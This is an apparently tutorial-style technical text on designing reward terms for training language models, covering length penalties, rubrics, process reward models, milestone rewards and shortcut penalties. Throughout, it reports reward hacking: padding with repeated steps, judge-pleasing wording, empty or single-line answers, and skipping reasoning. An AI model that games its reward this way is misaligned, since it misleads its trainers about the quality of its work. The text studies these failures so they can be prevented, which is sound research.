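The length penalty reflects a belief that a response longer than about 16,000 tokens is probably rambling, and that this becomes more likely as the response gets longer. A response of 18,432 tokens gets a penalty of (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so this response gets 0.5 in total if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. The penalty can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Even at 20,480 tokens, a correct response gets 0, while a short wrong answer gets −1.

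Adding the penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41 percent, or about one more of the competition's 30 problems solved, averaged over 32 attempts. The developers added their techniques one after another, so the gain could differ in another order. An earlier step, removing a badly designed penalty, had raised the score by twice as much.

The term does not penalize wasted tokens below the threshold. A 16,000-token response that repeats each step five times scores as well as a clean 2,000-token solution. The penalty can also encourage the policy to give up on problems it is unlikely to finish in time, because it gets −1 for stopping early with a guess and −2 for reaching the limit with no answer.

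### A length reward modelled on human learning

In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted response length to depend on how well the policy already handles a problem. They assume that people try many approaches to an unfamiliar problem, even messy ones, and condense the solution once the problem is familiar. For example, pupils who have just learned Pythagoras' theorem may derive it again each time they need it, and later just apply it.

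Their method is called Thickening-to-Thinning, or T2T. It uses p, the share of correct responses in the group, and a length score s, which rises from 0 to 1 as the response grows to 4,096 tokens and then stays at 1:

R = 1 − α·s·p for a correct response

R = α·s·(1 − p) for a wrong response

The constant α sets the strength of the length term, and Lin and colleagues used 0.2. In a group of eight, the rewards look like this:

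| Response | None correct | 2 of 8 correct | 6 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,024 tokens | – | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| Correct, 4,096 tokens | – | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| Wrong, 4,096 tokens | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Wrong, 1,024 tokens | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.013 |

The reward is highest for short correct answers and lowest for short wrong ones. It favors conciseness most strongly on problems the policy usually solves, and length most strongly on problems it usually fails. If α is below one half, every correct response scores higher than every wrong one.

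Lin and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. They measured accuracy on a single attempt and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. T2T scored higher than plain GRPO in 35 of these 40 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. The biggest single-attempt gain was on AIME 2024, where the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 29.1 to 39.6 percent. On the smallest model, GRPO still did better on MATH-500, by 68.9 to 66.9 percent. Thinning also worked as intended, cutting the average solution from 1,804 to 1,327 tokens on AIME 2024 problems that the largest model solved with either method.

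These results are good evidence that the reward works, but weaker evidence for the theory of learning behind it. The factor p ties length to mastery. When Lin and colleagues removed it on a 3-billion-parameter model, single-attempt accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 0.8 points on each benchmark. A length term that did not depend on mastery, rewarding long failures and short successes equally on every problem, kept nearly all of the improvement over GRPO.

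The obvious way to exploit T2T is to write a long wrong answer. If all eight responses fail, seven of them with 1,024 tokens and one with 4,096, GRPO gives the long one as large an advantage as a lone correct answer. The reward cannot distinguish a search through four approaches from 4,096 tokens of padding. Lin and colleagues' own analysis points to this weakness. They show that the update partly follows the gradient of

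p + α·E[s]·(1 − p)

where E[s] is the policy's average length score. If average length stays fixed, this quantity is highest when every answer is correct. But when p is near zero, almost all that remains is α·E[s], which the policy can raise just by writing more.

The 14-billion-parameter model's wrong answers got longer during training. Lin and colleagues interpret this as exploration, and the higher success rates over 64 attempts are consistent with this. The DAPO developers, however, found that their excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. The two projects gave long failures opposite rewards and both reported gains, but at different lengths. T2T stops rewarding extra length at 4,096 tokens, while DAPO's penalty begins at 16,384. A belief about length may hold only over a certain range, so a length term needs both a lower and an upper limit.

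### Correct tool use

An agent calls a tool by writing a structured request, such as the name of a search function and a query. A simple term rewards the share of requests that the tool accepts:

r_tool = valid calls / all calls, or 0 if there are no calls

Rewarding the proportion of tool calls that are valid reflects a belief that malformed calls are holding the agent back. Padding raises this proportion, as it does the language term. An agent that makes two valid calls out of four scores 0.5. If it also lists the contents of a directory 16 times, it scores 18/20, or 0.9, without doing any more useful work.

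A stricter version compares the agent's calls with a reference solution, giving credit for the right tool, argument names and values. The designer then assumes that the reference route is the only good one, so an agent that finds in one search what the reference found in three would lose credit. Yang and colleagues describe a similar reward for code, which measures how closely a program's structure matches that of a reference solution. A program with "less than" where the reference has "less than or equal to" would match almost perfectly but could still fail its tests, while a correct program that used a different algorithm would match badly.

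DeepSeek's results don't measure the benefit of a reward term for valid tool calls, because R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. A designer can estimate the benefit before training by reading failed attempts and counting how many failed because of a malformed call. The term will have little effect if nearly all calls are already valid. If many are malformed, blocking invalid syntax during decoding may solve the problem without changing the reward. The term is most useful when calls are well-formed but contain errors that a program can detect, such as a request for a file that does not exist.

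### Rubrics

For an open-ended question, the relevant knowledge may be a dozen separate facts about what a good answer contains. A rubric lists them as criteria, and an LLM judge decides whether a response meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward with a weighted average:

r_rubric = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake, called pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a question with 20 criteria counts no more than one with seven. An ordinary checker is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion.

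One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit for dissolved ions). The reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection is risky. The table shows the rubric applied to two invented responses.

| Criterion | Weight | Thorough answer, unsafe dose | Brief answer, safe dose |
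|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation steps | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
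| **Score** | | **0.81** | **0.68** |

The response with the unsafe dose gets the higher score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this effect compensation, where a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One remedy it describes is to group criteria and give credit only if the response meets every criterion in the group. If the two essential criteria above form such a group, with a combined weight of 2.0, the unsafe answer's score falls to 0.62 and the brief, safe answer's stays at 0.68.

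Weights can also misrepresent how much each criterion affects the reward when the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a judge's scores for met and unmet criteria varies by criterion. Suppose the judge scores one criterion 0.9 when met and 0.1 when unmet, and another 0.7 when met and 0.5 when unmet. With equal weights, meeting the first raises the reward four times as much as meeting the second.

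Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric, weigh the criteria itself, and give the response a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted average, but it makes the reason for a score harder to trace. To compare several rewards, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in this comparison used the single rating.

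| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so much of the useful knowledge was in the reference answer. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a language model wrote from reference answers, so experts may not need to write every criterion as long as someone reliable supplies the answers. In the main experiments, using one generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

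The importance labels and pitfalls, where human judgment should matter most, did not help in a separate test. Removing the labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model has trouble writing useful pitfalls because it must predict how another model will fail.

Their main result is a relative gain of up to 31 percent on HealthBench over training with a judge that had no rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and this evaluation, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, was smaller, at up to 7 percent, but is harder to attribute to the judge.

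### How a policy games a fixed rubric

A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the judges' decisions. At intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three models rejected.

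With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions, so by the end most of what the policy appeared to be learning was false credit. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36 percent of these errors, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29 percent it accepted a related but different point.

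The first kind of error matters when writing criteria that belong together. With a single criterion such as "states the dose and explains the risk", the judge has to notice if one half is missing. Splitting it into two criteria lets the judge check each half separately, and the program then gives credit only if both are met.

A stronger judge does not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the frontier models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

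Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what rubrics tend to reward. In their sample, 90.2 percent of the weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6 percent was on avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. A response that lists every relevant fact, adds three false claims and ends with standard warnings would score very well. After training, the models' responses were much longer and contained more incorrect claims. This evidence is correlational, each configuration was trained only once, and language models gave the final verdicts. The explanation is still plausible, because an expert can list what belongs in an answer far more easily than all the ways an answer can go wrong.

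### Rubrics that change during training

If the policy finds gaps that the rubric's author did not foresee, the author can add criteria as the gaps appear. DR Tulu (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trains models for deep research, uses such evolving rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues cite it for the argument that rubrics written in advance can miss behaviours and failures that emerge only as the policy changes. They also cite work that finds new criteria by comparing pairs of responses.

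Such a comparison makes pitfall criteria easier to write. If the policy pads its answers with disclaimers, the rubric writer can see the padding and add a criterion that penalises it, without having to predict it in advance. GRPO can still be used when the rubric changes, as long as the same version scores every answer in a group.

Changing the rubric has drawbacks, however. Average reward no longer shows progress, because a score of 0.7 in week two may be harder to earn than 0.8 in week one. Developers need a separate, fixed evaluation to tell whether the policy is improving. Changing the rubric also does little to correct a weak judge, which may misapply new criteria as often as old ones. If a language model writes the new criteria, they can miss faults that the model doesn't recognise. For example, a false medical claim that neither the policy nor the criterion writer can identify would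 persist through any number of rubric revisions.

### A procedure for writing one term

The same few steps apply whether the term is a line of code or a rubric. Suppose a designer wants a coding agent to run the project's tests before it finishes. The outcome reward is 1 if the code passes a hidden set of tests and 0 if not.

1. State the belief as a cause and an effect. "Good engineers run the tests" is too vague to be wrong. "An agent that runs the visible tests after its last edit will find and fix mistakes, so more of its code will pass the hidden tests" makes a prediction. If the designer values the behaviour for its own sake, as DeepSeek valued readable reasoning, the statement should name who benefits and how.

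2. Find the exceptions. Some tasks change only documentation, some projects have no tests, and some test suites take hours. Reading 50 of the current policy's episodes will probably turn up others. The term should be neutral in these cases, because an agent that rightly skips the tests should not lose reward for it. If the exceptions are common or hard to detect, the instruction belongs in the prompt.

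3. Choose something observable that the policy cannot produce just by writing it. The agent's statement that it ran the tests is poor evidence. The execution log is better, if it shows that a test command started after the last change to a file and ran to completion. The designer should then try to earn the reward without doing the work, for instance by running one trivial test. Requiring the project's full test command closes that gap.

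4. Bound the score. A bonus of 0.1, available once per episode, gives a failed episode at most 0.1 and a successful one at least 1. Repeating the tests earns nothing more. The bound does not protect groups in which every attempt fails, where even a small bonus decides the update. The developers can drop such groups, as DAPO does for groups that are all correct or all wrong, or give the bonus only to successful episodes.

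5. Write down, before training, what would show the belief to be false. A cheap check is to sample many episodes per task from the current policy and compare the success rates of those that ran the tests and those that did not. The decisive check is to train with and without the term. If the agent runs the tests far more often but passes no more hidden tests than the agent trained without the bonus, the belief was wrong for this policy, and the designer should remove the term.

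## Rewarding intermediate steps

A process reward scores every step of a response, unlike a bonus for a single event such as running the tests. Its scorer must therefore be able to judge steps the designer didn't anticipate. The designer must also choose a rule for combining the step scores, perhaps dozens for one response, into a single reward. Both the scorer and the rule can be flawed, and improving the rule won't fix a bad scorer.

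### Where step scores come from

Human labels carry the most knowledge, because a person judges each labelled step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K, which contains 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The labels used for training stopped at the first incorrect step. For labelling, the researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that an earlier scorer had rated highly, because those revealed the scorer's mistakes.

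"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its trained scorer by having it pick the best of many solutions to each problem. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, 78.2 percent of its picks were correct. On newer exam questions the figure was 72.9 percent, against 63.8 percent for a scorer trained only on final answers. But the solutions all came from a fixed model that had not been trained to raise the scores.

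Sampling can replace the labellers. The software cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and checks the answers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. The only human knowledge is in the reference answers, and the labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. If that model recovers from a wrong step 10 percent of the time, the step has a 57 percent chance of being labelled correct (1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57). If it reaches the right answer from a valid but difficult step 5 percent of the time, the step has a 66 percent chance of being labelled wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) shows both errors in a scorer trained this way. The scorer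 gave a low score to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23, and a high score to the claim that 481, which is 13 × 37, is prime.

A designer who uses an LLM judge puts their knowledge into the prompt. The judge in *Judge Before Answer* (2025) checks whether the reasoning is coherent and relevant and whether it supports the final answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tests a judge whose prompt lists known types of flawed reasoning that still reach the right answer. The judge's other criteria come from its training, and the designer did not write them and cannot easily inspect them.

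For agents, a designer can list milestones, which are events that should occur in a successful episode. A program can often detect them without a learned scorer. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) bases its milestones on changes that the environment reports, such as picking up an object in a simulated household or reaching a page closer to the right product in a simulated shop. In a few lines, a milestone list can record human knowledge of which events matter and often their order.

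In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared hand-written milestones with a list that a language model drew from successful runs and revised when it saw a better run. They trained agents to operate Android apps and also tested them on MobileMiniWob++, a set of tasks outside the training data. The table gives success rates in percent for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

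| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 52.1 | 32.8 | 57.6 |
| Outcome only | 26.7 | 55.6 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Hand-written milestones | 28.4 | 55.6 | 41.4 | 63.0 |
| Revised milestones | 31.0 | 57.6 | 44.0 | 61.1 |

Hand-written milestones matched or beat the outcome reward everywhere, though the gain on AndroidWorld was less than two points. Revising the list helped in three of the four columns. *MileGPO* (2026) infers milestones from states that recur in successful runs and traps from states that recur in failed ones, without a human-written list.

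### Step scores from outcome labels

A scorer can also learn from the checker's verdicts alone. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, do this with a method called PRIME. They train a second language model, φ, so that its score for a whole response predicts whether the response is correct. The score is β times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under φ divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score splits exactly into one part per token:

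r_t = β log [ π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything before it, including the prompt. Cui and colleagues used a β of 0.05, so a token gets a reward of about 0.035 if φ assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and about −0.035 if φ assigns it half.

PRIME doesn't need humans to judge steps. The scorer can keep learning during training because the checker already grades every new response. Cui and colleagues also tested a scorer that they trained beforehand and then froze. It started out accurate but got steadily worse at distinguishing the policy's correct responses from its wrong ones, while the scorers they updated got better.

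Over 240 training steps, PRIME raised the average score on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks from 28.8 to 41.0, while training on outcome rewards alone raised it to 36.9. PRIME reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40 percent of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME needed about half the time.

The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding step labels from sampled continuations did not further improve such a scorer. Better labels might still help. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) points out that PRIME's token scores are only as good as what the scorer learns from outcomes while the policy trains.

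### When step scores make training worse

A scorer that ranks finished solutions well can still be a bad reward. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2024, when few researchers had studied adding learned scores to an exact checker. They used PPO to train Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The reward gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. The table shows the smallest general-purpose model's accuracy on MATH when it always chose the most probable next token.

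| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Checker only | 30.6% |
| Checker and learned outcome score | 30.6% |
| Checker and step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Checker and normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Checker and normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |

The learned outcome score made no difference, probably because it was a less accurate version of what the checker already supplied. The step scores left the model worse than before training. Its responses became much longer and contained many more steps, most of them useless. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote headings such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93) without doing the work, then added single words and an emoji. These additions got low but positive scores, and the whole response received 146.42.

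This reward farming works because repeating steps can earn more than answering correctly. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the reward adds up all the step scores. A correct solution with five steps, each scored 0.8, gets 5 × 0.8 + 1 = 5. A response that repeats one harmless step twenty times, also scored 0.8 each time, and never answers gets 20 × 0.8 = 16. Even seven repetitions get 5.6. Raising the weight of a correct answer to 5, as in Gao and colleagues' runs, gives the correct solution 9, but twelve repetitions get 9.6, and a policy that can keep adding steps can outscore the correct solution at any fixed weight.

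Normalising the scores doesn't remove the incentive either. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) normalises step scores the way GRPO normalises outcome rewards, and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that token on. Adding a step with an average score no longer raises the advantage, but repeating a step that scores above average still does. This fits the table, where normalisation delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

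### Clipping and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies that limit the total. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each step score r_k and sets any positive result to zero:

r′_k = min(r_k − η, 0)

A good step earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so extra steps can never raise the reward. The second remedy, Delta, replaces each score with its difference from the next one. For a response with K steps:

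- r′_k = r_k − r_{k+1} for steps before the second-to-last
- r′_k = r_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
- r′_k = 0 for the last step, which the checker's verdict covers

When the step rewards are summed, every score cancels except r₁, the score of the first step. The rewards from any later step k onward sum to r_k, so the credit a step gets depends on its own score and not on how many steps follow. Unlike potential-based shaping, which it resembles, Delta can change which policy is best, because the policy generates the first step and can raise its score.

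Both remedies stopped the collapse. Accuracy was 30.3 percent with Clipping, 30.7 with Delta and 31.4 with both, compared with 30.6 for the checker alone. The combination also beat the checker alone on nearly every other model and measure. The gains over the checker were small, though, so Clipping and Delta mostly undid damage that the step scores had caused. On MATH, the strongest 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 83.30 percent before this training to 83.38 percent after it.

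### Scoring a response by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the addition itself. When researchers use step scores to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its lowest score, since one wrong step can spoil a proof. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, applies the same rule in training. If w is the worst step of a response with n steps, the return for step t, meaning the reward it gets credit for, is:

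- min(r_t, …, r_n) if t is at or before w
- 0 if t comes after w

They implement this by multiplying each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, so that the weighted scores add up to roughly the minimum. They leave the rest of the training code unchanged.

In the farming example, the lowest score is 0.8 in both responses. The correct solution gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and the repetitive one gets 0.8, so the correct solution scores higher. The table compares the rules and adds a wrong solution with one bad step in the middle. Clipping uses a threshold of 0.9.

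| Rule | Five steps at 0.8, correct | Twenty steps at 0.8, no answer | Four steps at 0.8, one at 0.1, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5.0 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| Clipping | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Delta | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Delta also prevents reward farming, but with it, a bad step lowers only its own credit and leaves the total reward unchanged. With PURE, a bad step also lowers the credit of every step before it.

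In one of Cheng and colleagues' real examples, a response had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. With summation, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every calculation step had a negative return, so training on such responses teaches the policy to plan and never calculate. With PURE, all nine steps had negative returns, and the first incorrect step had the lowest.

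Cheng and colleagues trained their step scorer on PRM800K and trained three policies on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they used both kinds of reward, the checker covered only a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Checker only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
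| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Runs with step scores needed about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the checker-only run's accuracy. When step scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had dropped to around 30 percent, below the starting model. This is strong evidence that the rule for combining scores matters. The evidence that step scores raise final accuracy is weaker. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using both rewards together beat the checker alone by 5 points on average, but 4.5 of those points came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. The figures also come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they don't show what happened later in training.

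Reward hacking appeared again around step 270, when the policy trained on step scores alone began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The same thing happened in every run without the checker. The scorer reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that no solution follows. Taking the minimum step score removes the reward for extra steps, but each added step can still lower the reward, so the safest response contains no mathematics.

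An earlier version failed differently because it compared each response with an average score per step, which put responses with many steps at a disadvantage. The policy learned to avoid the blank lines that marked the end of a step, so a whole solution counted as one step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by averaging over tokens instead.

Using the checker on a tenth of the problems kept training stable, but only if the step scores were not weighted too heavily. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. They tried counting repetitive responses as wrong, but the policy then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition test missed.

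### When the scorer mistakes style for rigour

Limiting the total step reward does not help if the scorer gives its highest scores to work that doesn't deserve them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems with step scores as the only reward. With one Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent.

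To find out what the scorer was rewarding, the researchers had another model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The starting model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641 before rephrasing and 0.472 after. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent, came from wording. The rest remained after rephrasing, but it did not reflect correct answers either.

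The second scorer, from the Qwen family, gave each response the score of its lowest-scoring step, as PURE does. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy's entire response had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." These conditions were harsh, since the policy was too weak to solve many AIME problems and no checker corrected it, but the results still show what the two scorers reward once a policy trains against them.

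The problem comes partly from the training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that even wrong solutions usually begin with several correct steps, so steps labeled correct can outnumber those labeled incorrect in datasets such as PRM800K. A scorer trained on such data tends to rate plausible but wrong steps as correct.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) separate this fault from the problem of summation by giving each response a single score for its reasons. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control policies, which are programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A program can try all 124,416 combinations of features to compute exactly which features a decision depends on.

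Training on this exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on access-control policies the model had not seen. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained with a flawed score that measured only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, a test the model can always pass by citing every feature. By the end, the flawed score was 0.940 and the exact score had fallen to 0.667. In one case, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The flawed score did some harm in all ten runs, though the amount varied when they repeated the experiment in other configurations.

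An outcome reward did not solve the problem there, because the model already gave the right decision almost every time and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal. An LLM judge did no harm, but it only identified the features that an explanation cited, and a program then scored the explanation. This division of labour is worth copying where the task allows it.

When intermediate steps can't be scored exactly, checking the final answer can at least limit the effect of errors in the step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that when a step scorer's ratings were the whole reward, the ratings rose quickly but correctness barely changed. When the step scores depended on the result of the final-answer check, ratings and correctness rose together.

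### When the scorer rejects a valid route

A scorer can also give a lower reward to a good method that its designer did not foresee. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a phone agent that learns to use a search bar instead of scrolling. In their system the agent must hit milestones in order, and missing one blocks credit for all later ones. Suppose a hand-written list for editing a contact reads "open the app, scroll to the name, open the entry, tap edit", and each milestone adds 0.1 to a reward of 1 for success. An agent that succeeds by scrolling gets 1.4, while one that succeeds by searching gets 1.1 because it never passes the second milestone. If a group of four contains two runs of each kind, GRPO gives the scrolling runs an advantage of 1 and the searching runs −1, so training would steadily remove the faster method even though all four runs completed the task.

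This error is harder to notice than inflated scores because the success rate can stay high and the reward curve can look normal while the policy stops using the better route.

In mathematical reasoning, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a solution as wrong from its first error onwards, whatever follows, and PURE's use of the minimum rests on a similar view. A policy that makes a mistake and then corrects it would therefore keep the low score. Cui and colleagues add that a wrong step can be useful because it may rule out an approach. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) allows for this by penalising only the thoughts in a failed solution that led directly to the wrong answer, and not unfinished ideas.

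The problem is probably worse outside mathematics, where rewards for steps and outcomes are likely to agree less closely, according to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). An agent can often undo a mistake, and several different sequences of actions may be equally good.

A designer can reduce the risk by defining milestones as states rather than actions. For example, an agent can reach the milestone "the contact's page is open" by scrolling or searching. The designer can also give milestone rewards only to failed runs, so that every successful route earns the same, and keep those rewards below the reward for success. Zheng and colleagues' tests partly support this. Performance fell most when they removed the partial-progress reward from failed runs, and it also fell when they added that reward to successful ones. A failed attempt by an unlisted route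 would still score lower than a failed attempt by a listed one, so the designer needs to revise the list when new routes appear.

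## Penalising known shortcuts

A designer who has seen an earlier policy skip its reasoning or edit a test file can lower the reward whenever a program detects the same behaviour. This avoids some of the problems with milestones, because a penalty doesn't require a list of valid solution routes. However, the detector will miss some shortcuts and flag some legitimate work.

### A composite reward for medical questions

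*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) introduces penalties for two shortcuts that earlier researchers had seen in models trained on multiple-choice medical questions. The model is prompted to reason inside one pair of tags and give the letter of its answer inside another. One shortcut is to put only the answer in the reasoning section. When asked how to treat a man with itchy, watery eyes, one model wrote there only that the most appropriate treatment was ketotifen eye drops, and then chose that option. The other shortcut is to reason outside the reasoning section.

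The reward combines a score for the answer with a penalty for each shortcut:

R = 1.0 × R_binary − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structural

R_binary has three published values:

- 1 if the answer is right and the format is right
- 0 if the answer is wrong and the format is right
- −1 if the answer is wrong and the format is wrong

To compute P_answer, the software converts the whole reasoning section into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The penalty is the highest similarity if that exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. P_structural is a fixed penalty for having too many words before the reasoning section.

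The weight on P_answer looks large enough to deter the shortcut when the detector works. With a similarity of 0.7, the deduction is 0.35. A right answer without reasoning then gets 0.65 and a wrong one −0.35, compared with 1 and 0 for answers with reasoning. Skipping the reasoning would raise the model's average reward only if it also raised accuracy by more than 35 percentage points.

The definitions are a clear case of specification risk, though, because R_binary is undefined for a right answer in the wrong format. Anyone who rebuilds the reward from the formula has to choose a value for that case. The table shows how each choice affects the reward for a right answer that follows a long preamble, assuming a fixed structural penalty of 1.

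| Value chosen for the missing case | Total reward | Compared with a wrong answer in the right format (0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Higher |
| 0 | −0.3 | Lower |
| −1 | −1.3 | Much lower |

The first choice makes correctness matter more than format, while under the other two the policy earns more reward for a well-formatted wrong answer than for a badly formatted right one. The accompanying text suggests the first choice, because it describes R_binary as 1 for a correct answer, but the formula makes that value depend on format as well.

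P_answer can also penalise good work. Suppose a model writes, "Itching in both eyes suggests an allergy, and antihistamine drops relieve it, so the correct answer is B." The reasoning is brief but genuine, and its last clause closely matches a stock phrase. If the similarity is 0.6 and the threshold 0.5, the response loses 0.3. A longer explanation with the same last clause might lose nothing, because the clause would contribute less to the embedding of the whole section. The penalty as written therefore favours reasoning that is long or never states its conclusion, neither of which a doctor reading it would want. P_structural counts only the words before the reasoning section and ignores any that come after.

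Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams. They tested each model on 200 other MedQA questions and on 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark outside the training data. The figures are percentages.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
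| Llama 3.2, original | 41 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned with composite reward | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
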